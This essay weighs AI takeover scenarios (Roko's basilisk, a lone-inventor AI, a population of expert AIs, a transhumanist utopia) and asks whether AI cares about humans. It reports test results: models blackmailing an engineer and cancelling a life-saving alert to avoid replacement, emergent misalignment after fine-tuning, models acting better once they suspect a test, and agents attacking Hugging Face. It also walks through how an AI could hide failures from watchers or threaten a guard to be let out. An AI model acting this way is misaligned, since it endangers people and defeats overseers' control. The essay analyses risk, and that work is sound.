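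Christiano is right that even a small preference for keeping humans alive matters if doing so takes few resources. The example of one kind species is some evidence that AI could be kind, but it is a poor basis for estimating a probability. Testing existing models gives us better evidence about AI than comparing it with ourselves.

### How current models treat human lives

When researchers ask models directly, the answers usually place a high value on human lives. In 2025 Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto gave 52 models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Larger models' choices tended to be closer to people's, though many models followed particular principles more rigidly than people do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models favor inaction in moral dilemmas, but are more altruistic than people when a sacrifice would benefit a group. However, GPT-4o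 valued American and Japanese lives unequally, which shows that a model can express concern for everyone and still rank their lives.

Everyday behaviour is mostly reassuring too. In 2025 Anthropic examined about 300,000 conversations in which its Claude models expressed values. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in about 3% of them, typically when someone asked for something harmful or unethical. However, these were ordinary conversations, in which the models didn't have to give anything up to be considerate.

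Tests that set people's interests against a model's task have had worse results. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes a test in which the model learned from fictional company emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The following month, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a more extreme scenario. An executive who plans to replace the AI is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic called the set-up extremely contrived, and the models may have treated it as fiction. But the executive had only threatened to get in their way, which is the kind of conflict that the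 extinction argument describes.

Models can also be careless with lives in war games. Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, reported in February 2026 that three leading models had played heads of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A model that plays a ruthless leader isn't necessarily ruthless, but that distinction would matter less if an army followed the model's advice.

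A model's good character can be surprisingly easy to change. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with people or ethics. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The training changed the model's attitude but left most of its ability intact, which counts against the idea that general ability brings concern for people with it. The result also suggests that a hostile character is among those a model learns from human writing, so hostility is a concern as well as indifference.

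Later training has improved some of this behaviour. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported much better results on tests of this kind. However, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, some of the bad behaviour returned.

### Why kindness now may not last

The good behaviour of today's AI systems might not carry over to more capable ones. A weak AI has little to gain from harming people, so even an indifferent one would usually cooperate until it grew stronger. More capable systems will also face choices that no test covered, and developers may train them much harder to get results than to consider people's interests.

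The behaviour of today's models is still evidence about future ones, because companies build new models with similar methods and would probably repeat their successes as well as their mistakes. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model cares if an indifferent model would be likely to pass too. Suppose a caring model passes 98% of the time. If an indifferent model passes only half the time, a pass nearly doubles the odds that the model cares. If the indifferent model is clever enough to recognise the test and behave well, it might pass 97% of the time, and a pass would raise the odds by only about 1%. A failure is informative in both cases, since a caring model would rarely fail. The best time to test whether AIs care for people is therefore while they are still bad at hiding indifference.

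## Which scenarios depend on these attributes

An AI that hides its indifference can do great harm only if it is also powerful, and how powerful it must be depends on what people imagine it doing. Four scenarios cover most of the range:

- Roko's basilisk: a future AI tortures people who failed to help create it.
- The lone inventor: one AI designs a decisive technology almost without trials and takes over before anyone can react.
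- The expert population: a vast number of AIs, each about as capable as a human expert but much faster, come to outnumber and outproduce people.
- The transhumanist utopia: AI ends ageing, copies minds into computers and revives the dead.

| Scenario | Knowledge | Power | Rationality | Attitude to people | What remains if AI falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | Enough to rebuild a dead person's mind | Simulating minds for very long periods | Carries out threats that can no longer change anything | Tortures some for the good of others | A story that might frighten someone |
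| Lone inventor | Designs that work almost first time | New technology that nobody can resist | One goal, pursued patiently and in secret | Indifferent | A slower takeover that people might detect |
| Expert population | Expert level | Known technology on a huge scale | Copies that cooperate well | Indifferent, or obedient to a few people | Very fast economic change |
| Utopia | How bodies and brains work, in full detail | Repairing or copying any brain | Careful about side effects | Cares about each person | Longer and healthier lives |

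### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described an AI that would punish people for what they had failed to do before it existed. The idea is known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk*, both get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice among specialists, therefore recommends defecting, even against an exact copy of yourself. But your copy will do whatever you do, so you are choosing between $10 and $1. Yudkowsky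 had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which takes into account such connections between the players' choices. Two players who each know the other follows this theory can cooperate.

Roko noticed that the connection might also work across time, and that someone could use it to make threats:

1. Alice lives before Bob but knows exactly how he will make decisions. If he will reward her for leaving him money and hurt her otherwise, she has a reason to pay him before he is born.
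2. A benevolent superintelligence could be in Bob's position. It would want to have existed sooner, because it could have saved more lives, so it has a reason to threaten people who could have speeded things up.
3. It therefore punishes people who knew about the risk of human extinction but didn't give all their spare income to reducing it. It concentrates on those who had thought of this argument, since only they could have responded to the threat.
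4. If they have died, it makes perfect copies of their minds and tortures the copies, which count as the same people.

Later accounts emphasize the last step. Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, quoted in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, describes a threat of torture lasting "billions of subjective years". *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four premises behind the idea and compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible rewards and punishments are so large.

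Copying a dead person's mind would take far more information than most people leave behind. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so storing even one bit about each would take 10^14 bits. Someone who typed 5,000 words a day for sixty years would leave about 110 million words, or roughly a billion bits after compression, which is about 100,000 times too few. Many of the connections probably don't matter to who the person is, and an AI could fill in others from general knowledge of brains. But a huge number of different minds could have written the same words, and the AI couldn't work out which one did, however intelligent it was.

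Running the copy is much easier. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a billion years of experience would take about 3 × 10^31 operations, far fewer than physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to do in a second.

The weakest part of the Roko's basilisk scenario is the AI's motive for torturing people who didn't help create it. Once the AI exists, torturing them can't change whether they helped. Human rulers sometimes punish old enemies to frighten new ones, but a superintelligence without rivals would have no new enemies to frighten.

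Roko's reply would be that timeless decision theory doesn't require an action to cause its benefits. Yudkowsky, who invented the theory, answered in 2014 that it requires each side to know a great deal about how the other decides. He thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a victim of this kind of blackmail even on purpose. The AI would also prefer people to believe the threat without having to carry it out. Let G be the value of a person's help and C the cost of punishing her. A policy of really punishing people is worth

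G × [P(she helps | it will punish) − P(she helps | it won't)] − C.

Someone in 2010 who can't inspect the AI's program will behave the same way in both cases, so the term in brackets is zero and only the AI's cost remains.

People can also make it a rule to accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail, so that a blackmailer who knows the rule gains nothing by threatening them. A different AI might just as easily punish everyone who *did* help, which is also the usual objection to Pascal's wager. Finally, Yudkowsky denied that an AI that tortured people could count as friendly, since torture and blackmail violate ordinary human values.

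*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* calls the usual reasons for dismissing the threat inconclusive. This is partly true, because nobody has a complete theory of bargains between agents that can't communicate. But gaps in the refutation aren't evidence that the threat works, and the information about the dead would still be missing.

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed could harm its readers. The ban persuaded many outsiders that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk, although most users had rejected it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* points out that retellings also reversed the argument. Roko wanted people not to build this kind of AI, but later articles described a demand to appease "an omnipotent AI".

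One modest version of the scenario does not depend on these attributes. A reader of *A few misconceptions* suggested that a confined AI could threaten to torture a billion simulations of its guard unless he lets it out, and tell him that he may be one of them. The AI could be bluffing, so it needs only a guard who is easily frightened.

*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* brings up the basilisk to cast doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the book's argument that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction doesn't depend on copying the dead or on threats from the future.

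### One AI that can't afford to fail

The standard example of a lone-inventor scenario is Yudkowsky's 2008 story, in which an AI orders custom proteins and soon has nanotechnology. The AI needs designs that work with hardly any testing, because failed tests take time and might expose it, but it doesn't need to know everything.

Suppose the plan has twenty steps, and a failure at any of them exposes the AI. If each step has a 90% chance of working, the chance that the whole plan works is

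0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

To reach 82%, the AI needs a 99% chance at every step. But suppose it can fail once at each step without anyone noticing, and its second try is as good as its first. Its chance of getting through a step is then

1 − 0.1² = 99%,

so it also succeeds 82% of the time. An AI that can hide one failure per step therefore does as well as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes. Whether this scenario requires an almost infallible mind depends on how closely people are watching.

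If nanotechnology proved too hard, an indifferent AI could look for human allies, as Cortés did, or use weapons that already exist. Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, describes superintelligences in a data centre controlling today's best robots to weld, screw and build. At an intermediate stage, they might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to allow this, because the first to build such an economy would gain an enormous economic and military advantage. Kokotajlo expects this process to end by default in takeover and extinction.

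The AI's owners would be helping it, so this route doesn't require secrecy at the beginning. But it takes years of building in plain sight, during which people could change their minds.

### Ten trillion experts

An example from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shows how little depends on omniscience. He imagines an AI that can do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do if they worked together at 100 times human speed and controlled trillions of robot bodies. Chaos would still stop it from forecasting next month's weather, but in one year it would do as much thinking as eight billion people do in 125,000 years.

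The literal version would need an extraordinary amount of energy. Epoch AI suggests assuming, for the sake of calculation, that an AI able to replace a remote worker needs one H100, an Nvidia chip that uses about 700 watts. Ten trillion of them at 100 times human speed would then need 10^15 chips and

10^15 × 700 W = 7 × 10^17 W,

about four times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Much better chips could reduce this a great deal, but people couldn't run anything like ten trillion such minds today.

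A far smaller population would still matter. Ten gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, would power the chips for 14 million of these workers, running at human speed around the clock. That is more than the number of full-time researchers in the world.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, doubted that one system could fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about your grandmother, citing a theorem that no learning method can beat all others on every possible task. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes replies that the system only has to be able to build another system for each job. The mathematician John von Neumann couldn't fold proteins in his head, but with thirty years, a laboratory and enough computers, he might have invented a program that could. An AI as able as von Neumann could also copy itself, train a specialist in advertising when it needed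 one, and think perhaps 100 times faster. Byrnes thinks it would probably also have better ideas than any human, but says we could call it "radically superintelligent" even without that.

The main weakness of this scenario is that a million experts don't automatically make an effective organisation. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and they would have to agree on what to do, wait for experiments and get materials. Today's models are also below the level the scenario assumes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests.

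A population of AIs that was indifferent to people might be dangerous without attacking them. A commenter on Byrnes's post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* expects AIs to grow in number during what looks like an economic boom, until humanity is so small by comparison that they can ignore it. Another reader doubts that AIs would create enough demand to sustain a boom, since they don't want films or fast cars. Byrnes answers that they could spend money on ambitious projects, as Jeff Bezos does when he spends about $2 billion a year on rockets.

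The AIs could also be dangerous even if they were perfectly obedient. A dictator with 14 million loyal AI experts would no longer depend on human officials, who can refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists concentrated power and highly destructive technologies as problems alongside AI takeover, and neither requires an AI with bad goals.

### Ending ageing and reviving the dead

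Optimists and pessimists often start from the same picture of AI. *The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction* (Urban, 2015), a blog post, presents superintelligence as either a dream or a nightmare. But the optimistic scenario usually requires more of the AI. An AI could take over by any method that works, but to cure everybody it would have to solve particular problems in eight billion different bodies without harming them. It would also have to care about people, or at least obey someone who does.

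Ending ageing is the least demanding of the three parts of the utopia, and some of its supporters don't rely on superintelligence at all. In *Choose radical healthy longevity for all*, Wood (2025) hopes that continuing medical progress will let people stay as vibrant in their eighties and nineties as they were in their twenties. Doctors would regularly repair the damage that builds up in the body, such as chronic inflammation and mutations in DNA. Even complete success wouldn't make anyone immortal. If everyone kept a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000, about that of a young American adult, half would die within 700 years.

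Uploading a mind would require scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce how it works, and nobody knows how much detail is enough. Even with a perfect upload, it would be unclear whether the copy is you or somebody else who remembers your life. Many people who laugh at the idea in Roko's basilisk that a tortured copy would be you accept the same idea when the copy is offered as a way to become immortal.

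Reviving the dead is harder still, except perhaps for people whose brains were well preserved. Freezing damages tissue, but if the structure that holds memories survives, a future machine might be able to read it. Cremation destroys that structure, so a machine would have to work from letters, photographs and other people's memories. It could build someone who convinced the family, but like the basilisk, it couldn't know whether it had recreated the right mind.

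Even if AI falls short of all this, people could still gain a great deal. Giving them twenty more healthy years would be one of medicine's greatest achievements.

### Does the danger depend on a godlike machine?

Some critics argue that without superintelligence, the danger from AI is ordinary. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He gives the example of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them in the summer of 2026. Newport blames OpenAI for removing the agents' restrictions and containing them poorly because it wanted a good result on a hacking test.

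Newport is probably right about the negligence, and better safeguards would help regardless of one's views on superintelligence. But he considers only cyberattacks and a "digital God", leaving out the case between them, a population of AIs as capable as human experts. Most of the catastrophic scenarios do fail if AI stalls below the level of human experts at open-ended work, but they don't fail just because AI can't be omnipotent.

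Byrnes's example supports the opposite claim, that the limits on a superintelligence hardly matter because it could outmatch humanity without getting near them, but only as far as the final balance of power is concerned. Limits also affect how long people have to respond. An automated economy that starts at a thousandth of the size of today's world economy needs ten doublings to match it. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or about five months at one every 16 days, which was Binder's figure for solar power and the factories behind it. Voters could replace a government and engineers could study several generations of AI in ten years, but they could do very little in five months.

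Kapoor and colleagues reject both claims. They chart attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think that only the potential is taken seriously by many AI company chiefs, who assume that "superintelligence is all powerful" and will overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to protect existing institutions as they are.

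Kapoor and colleagues want people to take seriously both AI's capabilities and the bottlenecks that slow their use. If AI discovers drugs faster than doctors can test them, for instance, they would ask which tests a computer could replace and how regulators could work faster. This is much more useful than promising cures for everything or observing that trials take years. Their account of the optimists is a little unfair, though. They cite Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a few years as an example of ignoring bottlenecks, but his essay lists five, including human consent.

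Their approach also applies better to the utopia than to a takeover. Regulators can delay a company that wants to sell a medicine, but an AI trying to release a disease would not seek their approval. Institutions that slow beneficial uses of AI may do little against hostile ones. This is one reason Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

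### When to assume the worst

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. As Cegłowski recounts in his talk on superintelligence, they calculated that it couldn't, and were confident because they understood the physics fairly well. Checking the worst case was sensible, since a mistake would have been irreversible and the check took almost no effort. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. Engineers designing a safeguard can reasonably assume extreme abilities instead, as in the omnipotence test.

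It is a poor way to decide which defences are worth having. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hostile AI would be unbeatable and a 90% chance that it would be very capable but fallible. Without defences, the fallible one wins 20% of the time, so the total risk is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%.

Now suppose that better monitoring and computer security cut the fallible AI's chance of winning to 5%. The total falls to

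0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

The defences nearly halve the overall risk, even though they do nothing against an unbeatable AI. Someone who considered only that case would call them futile.

That person's only remaining defence is not to build the machine, and MIRI argues that governments can avert catastrophe by a "sufficiently aggressive policy response". Prevention would remove the risk from both kinds of AI, so it is more valuable than monitoring if governments can achieve it. If they fail or act too late, as they may, the other defences would matter.

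The most extreme stories can also distract people from what they could do now. Butterick (2026), a programmer and lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, calls science-fiction scenarios "a vessel for fear" in *Big AI to humanity* and says they don't show the way to realistic policy. Butterick still accepts that AIs could hack their way out of confinement, and says this is already happening. Faith in a benevolent superintelligence can be just as distracting if people put off hard problems until it arrives to solve them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some of those problems will arise before a superintelligence exists.

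Roko's basilisk works like Pascal's wager, in which a vast reward or punishment outweighs a minute probability. Concern about AI in general doesn't depend on the probability being minute. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10%, and people buy insurance against much less likely disasters. It can be reasonable to prepare for a disaster without being certain that it will happen. When someone pointed out to Byrnes that there is no guarantee that AI won't stall for decades, he agreed but called that "the wrong threshold".
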